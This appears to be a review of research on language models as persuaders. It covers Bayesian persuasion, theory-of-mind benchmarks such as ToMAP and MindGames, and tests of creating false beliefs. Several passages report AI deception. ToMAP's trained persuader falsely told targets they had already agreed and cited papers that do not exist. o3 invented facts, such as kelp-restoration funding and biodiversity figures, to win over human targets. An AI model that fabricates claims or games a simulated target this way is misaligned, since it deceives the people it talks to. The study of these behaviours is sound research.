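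A persuader who uses the same popular line on everyone may sell many dehumidifiers, but is ignoring x. PersuasiveToM's question about the next strategy doesn't test whether a model can choose a strategy for a particular person, because the model can guess what a scripted persuader will say next without considering what effect other strategies would have.

### What to reveal to a judge

Economists have an exact solution to one version of the problem, in which the persuader can't lie and only decides what information the target receives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Before the investigation, she and the prosecutor both put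 the probability of guilt at 30%.

If the prosecutor reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The share of cases with a "guilty" report is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the probability that a defendant with such a report is guilty is

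0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

No investigation can do better against this judge. Her beliefs after the reports must average to the 30% she started with. If she convicts in a share c of cases, and is at least 50% sure each time, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6.

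Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply the model to sellers who offer free trials. An appliance shop might offer a free damp test that flags every wet basement and some dry ones, but not so many that customers stop acting on the result.

How many dry basements to flag depends on the customer, just as the best investigation depends on the judge. If the judge initially thinks the chance of guilt is 20% instead of 30%, the same "guilty" report raises her belief only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7), or about 37%, and she acquits everybody. To persuade her, the investigation should flag only a quarter of the innocent. The prosecutor therefore needs to know the judge's initial belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know it.

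The theory also assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation and reports the result honestly, so it doesn't cover a shop that secretly discards the tests that come back dry.

### Testing and training models as persuaders

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory as the framework for a test. One model argued for claims taken from online debates and earlier persuasion studies, while another, Llama-3.1-8B, played the target and rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive model, raised the rating by an average of 0.23 points after a single message and 1.27 after three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62.

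They also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it when the target's rating rose. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The improvement partly carried over to targets it hadn't trained against. With one of the two training methods, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B.

Cheng and You see several signs that the models behave as the theory predicts. Larger models varied their messages more as a conversation went on, which Cheng and You interpret as adaptive disclosure, but a model might also vary its messages to avoid repeating itself. Gains were generally larger when the target started with medium to high confidence in the claim, which only loosely matches the theory's prediction that gains are largest at medium confidence.

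The test also leaves out most of what makes the prosecutor's problem solvable. The persuader just writes arguments, without committing to an investigation or having to report its result. The targets also seem less rational than the judge. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision jumps at 50%, and a seven-point scale has six smaller jumps to exploit. If each rating covers an equal range of belief, and the target's initial beliefs are accurate on average, a persuader can raise the average rating by at most one point this way. DeepSeek-R1 raised Llama's by 1.27 and Mistral's by 1.81. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models aren't perfectly rational targets.

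A persuader can do well on this test by arguing well in general. Both small and large models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and impact. Cheng and You didn't test whether using different strategies for different targets helped.

### What models choose when nobody asks them to persuade

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined which persuasive techniques models use in ordinary conversations. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. In half the conversations, the assistant had no instruction to persuade.

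Even without that instruction, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies that Poungpeth and colleagues analysed contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies. Encouragement and giving reasons both count as techniques, and it is hard to give advice without either, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. The researchers also caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

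They found a technique in only 63.4% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, and a logical appeal in 22.6%. Length may explain part of the difference, since chatbots tend to write long replies, which have room for more techniques.

The models' choice of technique depended a good deal on the topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The user's style mattered less, and logical appeal was the most common technique for all 15 styles. The models did make some sensible adjustments to style. Compliments became 16 percentage points more common when the user told a personal story, and appeals to evidence became 12 points more common when the user asked about facts.

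When told to be persuasive, the models used logic even more often, in 77.4% of replies, and used much more framing. They invited the user to reflect in only 3.7% of replies, down from about 21%. Their preference for logic is consistent with how models underrated purely emotional appeals on ChangeMyView, although some people are surely easier to persuade with fewer arguments.

The models may still have tailored their replies in ways these figures don't measure. A salesperson could talk to one customer about noise and another about mould, and both would count as logical appeals. The labels are also uncertain for some techniques. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned them, and when two experts labelled a sample of the models' replies, the kappa for their agreement averaged only about 0.6 across techniques.

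### Following a route for a given audience

ToMELP, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tells a language model who its audience is and how to persuade them. The audience is either analytical and interested in evidence, or short of time and reliant on simple cues. The language model has to continue a conversation from PersuasiveToM using either the central or the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model. It receives six facts and three counterpoints for the central route, and phrases that appeal to authority, consensus, liking, reciprocity and scarcity for the peripheral route.

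Each model wrote some replies with its own estimate of the two speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions in the prompt, and some without it. Another model then rated from 0 to 2 how much each reply would change the target's attitude, and judged whether the reply followed the required route.

| Model | Attitude change without estimate | With estimate | Kept to route without estimate | With estimate |
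|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.43 | 57% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.09 | 1.10 | 78% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.93 | 1.07 | 80% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 68% | 77% |

All five models' replies scored at least slightly higher on attitude change with the estimate, but two of the models kept to the route less often. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may become more persuasive by using cues instead of the evidence it was supposed to use. For example, it would say more about the neighbour to an analytical customer who wants to know how much water the machine extracts.

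Wang and colleagues didn't have people check the judging model's scores. That model may simply give higher scores to replies that mention the target's concerns, whether or not those replies persuade anyone. ToMELP also tests only part of the ability to choose a strategy. It assigns both routes for every audience, so the model being tested never has to choose which one suits the customer.

### Estimating the target's mind before replying

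Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, built a persuader that receives an explicit estimate of the target's opinions before each reply. It works in four steps:

1. The persuader, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, lists objections that the target might have to its claim.
2. A separate, much smaller program reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the target agrees with each objection.
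3. The persuader's prompt then includes three objections and the estimates, such as that the target's agreement with the first is 7 out of 8.
4. The persuader writes a private plan, followed by the argument that the target will see.

Han and colleagues then trained the persuader by rewarding it mainly for increasing the target's agreement. Because language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, they asked the target about both. If s(Q) is its agreement with the claim on a scale from 0 to 4, and s(¬Q) its agreement with the opposite, the combined score is

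S = 0.5 + (s(Q) − s(¬Q)) / 8

A target that agrees equally with both therefore gets 0.5, the neutral score.

On average, the untrained model raised agreement by 11.8 points out of 100. Ordinary training, without objections or estimates, increased this to 13.8, and ToMAP reached 17.5. GPT-4o managed 12.5 and DeepSeek-R1 17.0, though both are far larger. The benefit depended heavily on which model played the target, as these averages over three sets of topics show:

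| Target | Untrained | Ordinary training | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 16.5 | 10.6 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 12.9 | 22.6 |

ToMAP's persuader was trained to persuade Qwen2.5-7B, and its attitude estimator was trained on the same model's answers. Against Llama, ToMAP did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimator was fitted to Qwen rather than Llama. Against Phi-4, it did much better than ordinary training, but only because ordinary training had made the persuader worse.

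To find out how much the estimates contribute, Han and colleagues replaced them with random ones. The table gives the average results against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Information about the target | Average rise in agreement |
|---|---|
| Objections only | 11.9 |
| Objections and random attitudes | 17.8 |
| Objections and estimated attitudes | 19.2 |
| Objections and actual attitudes | 19.1 |

The trained persuader kept most of its advantage when the estimates were random, although Han and colleagues call them crucial. Using real estimates of this target's attitudes added only about 1.4 points. Training with the estimates seems to have taught the persuader a way of arguing that works on Qwen2.5-7B regardless of its attitudes at the time. Han and colleagues found that ToMAP made more concessions, looked more often for common ground and answered more objections in advance, all of which could help with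 any target. The "objections only" version was trained in a separate run, so part of its deficit may be due to chance.

The method in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* also estimates the target's mind first, but draws on similar moments from other conversations. Ma and colleagues begin by having the model summarise the latest exchange. They retrieve the five moments with the most similar summaries and count how often the target was unwilling, hesitant or willing. Then they combine those shares with the model's own probabilities:

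P(desire) = α × P_model(desire) + (1 − α) × P_examples(desire)

In the main experiment α is 0.5, so the two count equally. In the second step, the method gives the model similar moments in which the target had the same desire, and the model describes what this target believes. In the third, the method retrieves ten moments that resemble both the summary and the belief, and combines probabilities again to choose a strategy, this time giving the model's own probabilities a weight of only 30%.

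With this method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the target's belief rose from 38.6% to 54.6%. Its gain in predicting the next strategy probably came more from the examples than from reasoning about the target's mind. When Ma and colleagues tried two methods that make a model reason about mental states without retrieving examples, Qwen3-8B scored only 23.7% and 21.9% on strategy, compared with 39.8% with them. Retrieved examples help a model predict a script, which a persuader with a real customer doesn't have.

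A small test with people is therefore more interesting. Six volunteers each chose five topics and talked to three persuaders: GPT-5, GPT-5 with chain-of-thought prompting, and Qwen3-8B with the new method. Five graduate students with a background in linguistics compared the replies and judged Qwen more persuasive than plain GPT-5 in 42.8% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.3%. Against GPT-5 with chain-of-thought prompting, the figures were 42.5% and 36.3%. The students rated how persuasive the replies seemed, and their ratings don't measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

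### A missing ability or an unused one

If a model persuades better after estimating the target's mind, it may have lacked the ability to do so before, or it may have had the ability and not used it. The source of the estimate can show which is true. In ToMELP, each model received its own estimate, which contained only what it could have worked out from the conversation. If the judged gains are real, the models had some understanding of the target that they weren't using.

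Ma and colleagues' results for GPT-5 support the same conclusion. They tested two methods that add reasoning but no examples. With the better one, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 21.8% to 31.7% on the target's belief and from 22.8% to 27.1% on strategy, but fell slightly on the target's desire, from 71.6% to 69.3%. So GPT-5 had some unused ability, but using it didn't help much in choosing the scripted strategy.

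The small model in ToMAP seems to have been unable to judge its target's attitudes. When Han and colleagues asked it to place them on a five-point scale, it was right 21.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Giving it estimates of those attitudes without further training helped little and sometimes made it less persuasive, so it couldn't use the information either.

GPT-4o identified the target's attitudes correctly 39.7% of the time, which suggests that larger models can infer some of what the target thinks. Han and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4o would persuade better if it had the estimates. Their specialised program scored 59.6%, but it had learned from about 25,000 examples of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. A salesperson with that much experience of one customer would presumably read that customer well too. A salesperson can also ask what is bothering the customer, which ToMAP's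 training doesn't specifically encourage.

### Targets played by language models

In most of these experiments, a language model plays the target, and a persuader's score can depend more on which model that is than on the persuader. Cheng and You found that a single message from DeepSeek-R1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's rating by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.71 and Mistral-7B's by 1.48. Even an untrained model with three billion parameters raised Mistral's rating by 1.21 points, about five times as much as DeepSeek-R1 raised Llama's.

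To check whether Llama could reasonably stand in for a person, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations in which it played the person being persuaded. The reviewers mostly found its changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. But readers can find a reaction plausible even if a person who actually held the view would have reacted differently.

Direct comparisons with people are less encouraging. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, models played ChangeMyView posters, and their decisions about whether a reply had changed their view differed from those of the real posters. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models' belief changes differed significantly from those of matched human participants unless the models started from realistic stances. ToMAP's targets initially opposed the claim because they were instructed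 to.

Another model's objections may also be unusually easy to guess. When Han and colleagues asked the persuader and the three target models for arguments on the same topics, the models gave similar ones. A human customer might refuse the dehumidifier because it looks like the one in her ex-husband's flat, an objection that a model is unlikely to list.

Training against a simulated target can also teach a persuader to exploit that target. In early experiments, Han and colleagues' persuader claimed that the target had already agreed, and cited scientific papers that didn't exist. Han and colleagues reduced this behavior by changing the prompts and rewards, but don't consider the problem solved. Such tricks might work on some people too, though someone who has just refused will probably notice a false claim that they agreed.

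### How much the choice of strategy matters

Even with human targets, the choice of strategy may explain little of the outcome. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* analyses the 1,017 PersuasionForGood conversations, 53.6% of which led to a donation. The researchers grouped the strategies into 11 categories and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that was reliably associated with whether the target donated.

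They also measured how well the categories predicted donations together, using

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(no predictors)

L is the likelihood, the probability that a statistical model gives to the outcomes that occurred. The measure is 0 if the predictors are useless and 1 if they predict every donation perfectly. It was 0.015 for the strategy categories. Adding how positive and interested the target sounded during the conversation raised it to 0.082, which is still low.

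Some individual strategies had larger associations with whether targets donated. Targets donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations that used guilt, compared with 56.0% of the others. The figures were 72.2% and 52.2% for reciprocity, and 63.5% and 51.2% for commitment and consistency. The result for guilt was about the same when two other models did the labelling.

These differences don't show that the strategies caused the outcomes. Persuaders may try guilt after the target has refused. Donations were rarest when guilt first appeared late in the conversation, at 15.6%, compared with 45.9% when it appeared early. Persuaders may also use reciprocity after the target has agreed. In the researchers' example, the persuader says "That's great!" and then offers to match the donation, so the target had probably already agreed to give.

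*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI tried to persuade people in three scenarios. Strategy didn't significantly predict success (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.49 to 1.34). This is weak evidence that strategy doesn't matter, since the interval includes one strategy roughly halving the odds of success or raising them by a third.

A strategy can also have no effect on average and still be well worth choosing for the right person. Suppose that "only two left" makes hurried customers 20 percentage points more likely to buy and suspicious customers 20 points less likely. If the shop gets equal numbers of both, the line has an average effect of zero. But a salesperson who can tell the customers apart, and uses it only on the hurried ones, will raise sales by 10 points overall. In general, the value of choosing for the individual is

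V = average over x of [max over s of P(success | s, x)] − max over s of [average over x of P(success | s, x)]

The first term is the success rate of a persuader who picks the best strategy for each target, and the second is the success rate of one who uses the best single strategy on everyone. The donation study looks at average associations, so it can't show how large V is. To measure what a model gains by choosing strategies, researchers would have to assign strategies to people at random, then check whether the model's choice for each person works better than the best single strategy. ToMAP's comparison with random attitudes comes closest to this. The target was a language model, and knowing its own attitudes accounted for about 1.4 points of a 19.2-point rise in agreement.

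## Planning influence when the target's mind is hidden

In ToMAP, a separate program estimated the target's opinions and put the estimates in the persuader's prompt, so the persuader never had to ask about them. In an ordinary conversation, nobody supplies such estimates. The persuader has to notice what it doesn't know about the target and find it out before deciding what to say, as a salesperson can by asking a customer why they are hesitating.

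Influencing someone whose mind is hidden takes planning theory of mind, the use of a causal model of another person's mind to plan how to change it. The idea comes from *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022), which points out that people use theory of mind to change what others think and do, as well as to predict it. A persuader could say countless things, most of which nobody has tried on this target, so it helps to have a causal model of how the target would respond. The paper contrasts this approach with two less demanding methods, predicting people from statistical regularities and repeating whatever has worked on people before.

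### Beliefs and desires as causes

Moore and colleagues use "associative model of a mind" to mean, roughly, one that predicts people from regularities. If a causal model makes an action depend on both a belief and a desire, it implies that getting someone to act requires both, while stopping them requires removing only one. A set of associations may not imply this. For example, a salesperson can sell a dehumidifier only if the customer believes that it works and wants a dry basement, so undermining either the belief or the desire is enough to lose the sale.

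*How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) tested whether people grasp this asymmetry. In one animated story, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas, and the aim is to get it to go to a chair. Putting grapes on the chair gives the monkey the right belief, and removing the bananas, which are somewhere else, makes it want the grapes. In other stories, the aim was to make an animal leave its place. Each time, participants chose between a character who said both changes were necessary and one who said a single change would do.

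The 80 adults chose both changes 89% of the time when the aim was to cause an action, and 53% when it was to prevent one. Children aged 8 to 10 showed the same pattern, with 94% and 63%. Children aged 5 to 7 chose both changes about equally often, 78% and 74%, which is consistent with following the rule "do as much as you can". Adults also chose both fairly often when one would have been enough, but Wu and colleagues consider this rational if the changes take little effort and don't always work.

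### Children who fit an argument to a listener

Other psychologists have studied the same ability by asking children to persuade someone. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) reviews several of these studies. In one, by Bartsch and London, children aged 4 to 12 picked the argument most likely to convince a character's mother to buy a pet or a toy. In others, children tried to talk a puppet into eating broccoli, or an adult into lending them an iPhone. Children who did better on tests of theory of mind tended to offer more arguments, or arguments that suited the listener better.

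Barajas and colleagues asked 143 children what they would say to a friend's mother to get the last slice of birthday cake. "I am very hungry" earned fewer points than telling her she was an excellent cook. Children who understood emotions better scored higher, but tests of understanding beliefs didn't predict the score. The scoring partly builds in a link to theory of mind, because it gave extra points for arguments about the listener and about mental states. The study also couldn't show which arguments work, since an experimenter played the mother and asked for another argument whatever the child said.

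### A game with nine facts

Moore and colleagues credit the children's studies with testing a causal understanding of minds in a real interaction, but think they are too simple to reveal differences between adults. So they built a harder game, MindGames, in which a persuader exchanges messages with a target who must choose one of three proposals. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live arena in which language models compete, is a different test with the same name.

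Each of the three proposals affects three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. In one scenario, the proposals are about AI policy and affect the safety and control of language models, the speed of development, and public trust. Suppose the target likes all three outcomes and the persuader wants proposal A. The effects below fit the rules of the game, and an asterisk marks each fact the target doesn't know.

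| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Increases* | No effect |
| B | No effect | Increases* | Increases* |
| C | Decreases* | No effect | Increases |

The target gives a proposal one point for each increase in something it likes and subtracts one for each decrease, counting only the effects it knows about.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
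|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Those five, A's effect on speed and C's effect on safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To win, the persuader has to disclose two facts and withhold two others. A target that learns only about A's effect on speed finds A and C equally good and stays with C, while one that learns everything chooses B. The right facts to disclose depend on the target's preferences, which change from game to game. A target that dislikes fast development would count A's effect on speed against A.

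In Moore and colleagues' first experiment, as in Bayesian persuasion, the persuader decides what the target learns. But the target in the experiment never considers what the persuader is leaving out, whereas in the theory's example of a prosecutor persuading a judge, the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The game has two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and could win with a single well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither and has to ask.

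### What a random persuader would score

Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by disclosing facts at random. Although there are only three proposals, the chance is much lower than one in three, because the target starts out preferring a different proposal and would also reject the persuader's if it knew everything. Of the nine facts, two are helpful, two are harmful and five make no difference because the target already knows them. The persuader picks n times and may pick the same fact more than once.

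The chance of never picking a harmful fact is (7/9)ⁿ. If that happens, every pick came from the other seven facts. The chance of missing one particular helpful fact is then (6/7)ⁿ, and the chance of missing both is (5/7)ⁿ. Subtracting (6/7)ⁿ once for each helpful fact counts the games that miss both twice, so the formula adds (5/7)ⁿ back:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

For six disclosures, this is about 0.221 × 0.340, or 7.5%, the formula's maximum. A persuader who discloses less will probably omit a helpful fact, and one who discloses more will probably reveal a harmful one. Moore and colleagues used a rounder 10% as the chance level in their first experiment and 7.5% in the other two.

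The formula assumes that a single harmful fact always makes the attempt fail. In the example above, though, one harmful fact only makes B tie with A, and the target in the first experiment breaks ties in favour of whichever proposal it preferred first. The true chance level may therefore be somewhat higher.

### Asking too late

In the first experiment, the target was a bot. GPT-4o judged whether each message disclosed a fact, asked a question or did neither, and a fixed rule then chose the proposal. The bot believed whatever it heard about the proposals and answered questions truthfully, but never volunteered anything. Flattery and urgency had no effect on it. It gave a stock reply to any message that neither disclosed nor asked anything, and that reply mentioned that it would answer questions about what it knew and liked.

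The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering and released in April 2025. Each row of the table covers about 200 games, and the last two columns give averages per game.

| Persuader | Target's mind | Games won | Questions asked | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Humans | Revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3 | Hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
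| Humans | Hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |

o3 succeeded about three times as often as people when it could see the bot's mind, but did no better than a random persuader when it couldn't. People's 29% success rate is very unlikely to be luck, because they disclosed only two or three facts per game on average, and three random disclosures would include both helpful facts less than 7% of the time.

Although o3 asked more than three-quarters as many questions as people did, it disclosed twice as many facts, and it could do so before it knew which ones would help. In one game that Moore and colleagues print, o3 spent three messages telling the bot that proposal A would speed up development and increase public trust. In the fourth, it asked how the bot felt about these effects and learned that the bot disliked both. It couldn't take the facts back, so it tried to rescue the proposal by claiming that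 the effect on safety was three times as large as the others. The game's rules gave it no grounds for this claim, and the bot ignored it.

The human results are hard to interpret. If people were inferring the bot's mental state and using it to plan, seeing that state should have helped them, but they did slightly worse in the revealed condition. The difference could be chance. Some people never won a game while others won every one they played, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical person can do. The task may be hard partly because players can have as many as seventeen pieces of information to keep track of.

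The human games come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which tested o3's predecessor, o1-preview. With the target's mind revealed, o1-preview won 78% of games. With it hidden, o1-preview won somewhere between 10% and 20%; the paper reports inconsistent figures for this condition. The newer o3 did no better in either condition.

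### People in place of the bot

In the second experiment, people played the target. Moore and colleagues told them what to like and dislike, and offered them a dollar for making the best choice by those values. In the third, targets used their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated beforehand with a survey. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

| Target | Mind | Persuader | Games | Won | Questions | Facts |
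|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | o3 | 43 | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | Humans | 44 | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | o3 | 35 | 66% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | Humans | 62 | 35% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | o3 | 23 | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | Humans | 57 | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
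| Person with own values | Revealed | o3 | 18 | 94% | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Person with own values | Revealed | Humans | 48 | 54% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Against people, o3 won about half of its games in the hidden condition while asking almost no questions. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed condition of both experiments, but not in the hidden condition of either.

The samples are small because Moore and colleagues discarded more than half of the games. In each experiment, they dropped a few dozen unfinished games and a larger number in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. In the second experiment, 184 of 413 games remained, and in the third, 146 of 422. In the third experiment, they removed about three-quarters of o3's finished games but only about half of those with human persuaders. The 94% figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games.

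Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis with the mismatched games included. o3's advantage in the revealed condition remained in both experiments. In the third experiment, its lead in the hidden condition also became significant, while its apparent jump from 43% to 94% when it could see the target's values was no longer reliable. The larger sample is also flawed, because a target whose first choice didn't fit their values may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

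### How o3 won people over

Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as the people. In the second experiment's hidden games, it would have sided with the persuader in 2% of cases, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. Almost all the people who were persuaded changed their minds for reasons that would not have swayed the bot.

In the second experiment, people made the same choice as the bot 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time, and a better one the remaining 19%, so choosing differently from the bot doesn't mean they made mistakes. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot always kept its earlier favourite, but a person could reasonably take the one the persuader wanted. Some games also contained a proposal that was better for both sides than the target's first choice.

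Human targets also revealed more than the bot did. A person might ask which option would do most for the environment, and so show the persuader what they care about without being asked. This would have helped o3 especially, since it had been much better than people at choosing facts once it had information about the target's mind.

Another difference is that o3 could invent details. The game specifies only whether a proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect each of the three things. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a target who was worried about marine life that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. It told another that building reefs around the turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%. Both targets chose its proposal. The bot had no way to respond to such details, but a person may find them very convincing. Moore and colleagues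 didn't measure how many of o3's wins depended on invented details.

Moore and colleagues' statistical analysis gives little support to their suggestion that people may have been swayed by the volume of information. The number of different facts disclosed was not reliably related to success, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for the type of persuader. If o3's long messages helped, it was probably because of their content.

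### Can one persuade without planning theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that a language model can persuade people without planning theory of mind. They argue that winning when the bot's mind is hidden requires this ability, and o3 won no more often than chance, so it shows no evidence of having it. But o3 still persuaded people. The researchers think that o3 relies on an associative model of the mind, and that people also have a causal one, which they use when nothing easier works.

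The second step is convincing within limits. A persuader that wins half its games while asking 0.4 questions per game doesn't need to question its targets. Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions when their targets were people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most mind-reading in everyday life may not involve explicit reasoning.

However, failing to persuade the bot in the later experiments doesn't show that a persuader was ignoring the target's mind. Human persuaders would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of their hidden games in the second experiment, although people had won 29% against it in the first. In the second experiment they were talking to people, and what works on people often doesn't work on the bot. A persuader could also use an excellent model of someone to plan how to change their mental state, for example by talking them into caring less about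 choice on a school menu, and the comparison with the bot can't detect such planning.

The claim that o3 lacks planning theory of mind therefore rests almost entirely on its 6% score in the first experiment. Moore and colleagues concede that the score could have several other explanations.

Noise in the classifier, GPT-4o, may explain some of the gap. The researchers checked 74 of the persuaders' messages by hand and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact, though it made few errors about questions. A missed disclosure could make a persuader lose the game. But GPT-4o also classified o3's messages in the revealed condition, where o3 won 65% of the time, so noise is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

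The bot's unhelpfulness is a better explanation for o3's deficit. Language models have learned mainly from conversations in which people volunteer what is relevant, and the bot doesn't do this, so a persuader that waits for hints will get none. People did better with the same bot, but they may adapt faster to an awkward partner, which isn't quite the same as having a causal model of its mind. One test would be to let the bot mention what it likes without being asked and see how much of the deficit remains.

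The remaining possibility is that o3 is weak at planning over several steps, or at keeping track of what it knows. To win in the hidden condition, it had to work out which questions to ask, recognise when it had enough answers, and then choose two facts. It chose the facts very well in the revealed condition, so its trouble was with the earlier steps.

The 2025 study offers a clue about what goes wrong there. Moore and colleagues tried several changes to the hidden game to get o1-preview to ask questions. Hinting that questions might be useful made little difference. Showing the model a successful game raised its score from about 20% to 60%. When they made it choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80% of games, about as often as when it could see the bot's mind. With only 20 games of each version, these figures are rough, but the improvement is too large to be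 luck.

So o1-preview could ask the right questions and use the answers, but it failed because it didn't do so unprompted. This looks more like a bad habit than a missing model of the mind, and a format that forces a choice largely fixed it. Moore and colleagues don't report trying this format with o3. They see asking unprompted as what planning theory of mind consists of, since someone with a working model of the target would notice that they were missing something.

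The same point makes a future success harder to interpret. Anybody can memorise the rule "Ask what they know and what they like before you say anything". *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) prompts its persuaders to ask about the target's concerns before arguing, and acknowledges that success then partly measures how well a system follows the advice. A model that had learned the rule in training might do very well at MindGames without understanding its targets any better than o3 does.

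Results from another interactive game also suggest that reasoning models don't automatically do better at this. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* reports that language models lag behind people on important measures of play. Reasoning models did significantly worse than older models on theory-of-mind tests built into the game.

### Changing beliefs without talking

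A newer model did much better on a test in which it had to change beliefs through its actions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 40 people in a simulated building with rooms, objects and characters. Each player was told what each character should end up believing. The characters went wherever the player sent them and believed only what they had seen.

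Suppose the goal is for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The player takes Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sends Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop to reception. The plan fails if she sees that last move. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, and some involve what one character believes about another's belief.

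There were 600 tasks, 440 of which required at least one false belief. For comparison, Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believes what, and counted it as passed if a model answered every question correctly. Their reported counts and differences imply the following percentages of tasks completed:

| | False beliefs, by acting | False beliefs, by answering questions | True beliefs, by acting |
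|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% | 88% |
| Humans | 55% | – | 89% |

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform people, and it did so only at creating false beliefs. Creating true beliefs seems to take much less planning, because a small 2024 model, Claude 3 Haiku, did as well as GPT-5 at it but succeeded at only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. A player can often give someone a true belief just by leaving them in the room to see what happens.

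Benchmarks such as PersuasiveToM, in which a model only reads and answers questions, may not show how well it can influence beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than GPT-5 at saying who believed what, but less than half as good at causing false beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well at both overall, but not on the same tasks. It completed 74 false-belief tasks despite getting their questions wrong, and failed 62 despite getting their questions right.

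The human score of 55% probably underestimates what people can do, since participants had one attempt at each task and may not have been very motivated. But they also had help that the models didn't. People did so badly in a pilot with a text version like the models' that Slater and colleagues gave them a picture of the rooms and let them drag objects around it. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks.

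Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5's success varied more across settings, such as a hospital or a hotel, than people's did. They suggest that models may depend more on associations between words than people do. But on the false-belief tasks, success varied by only about four percentage points for GPT-5 and two for people. With 88 tasks in each setting, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

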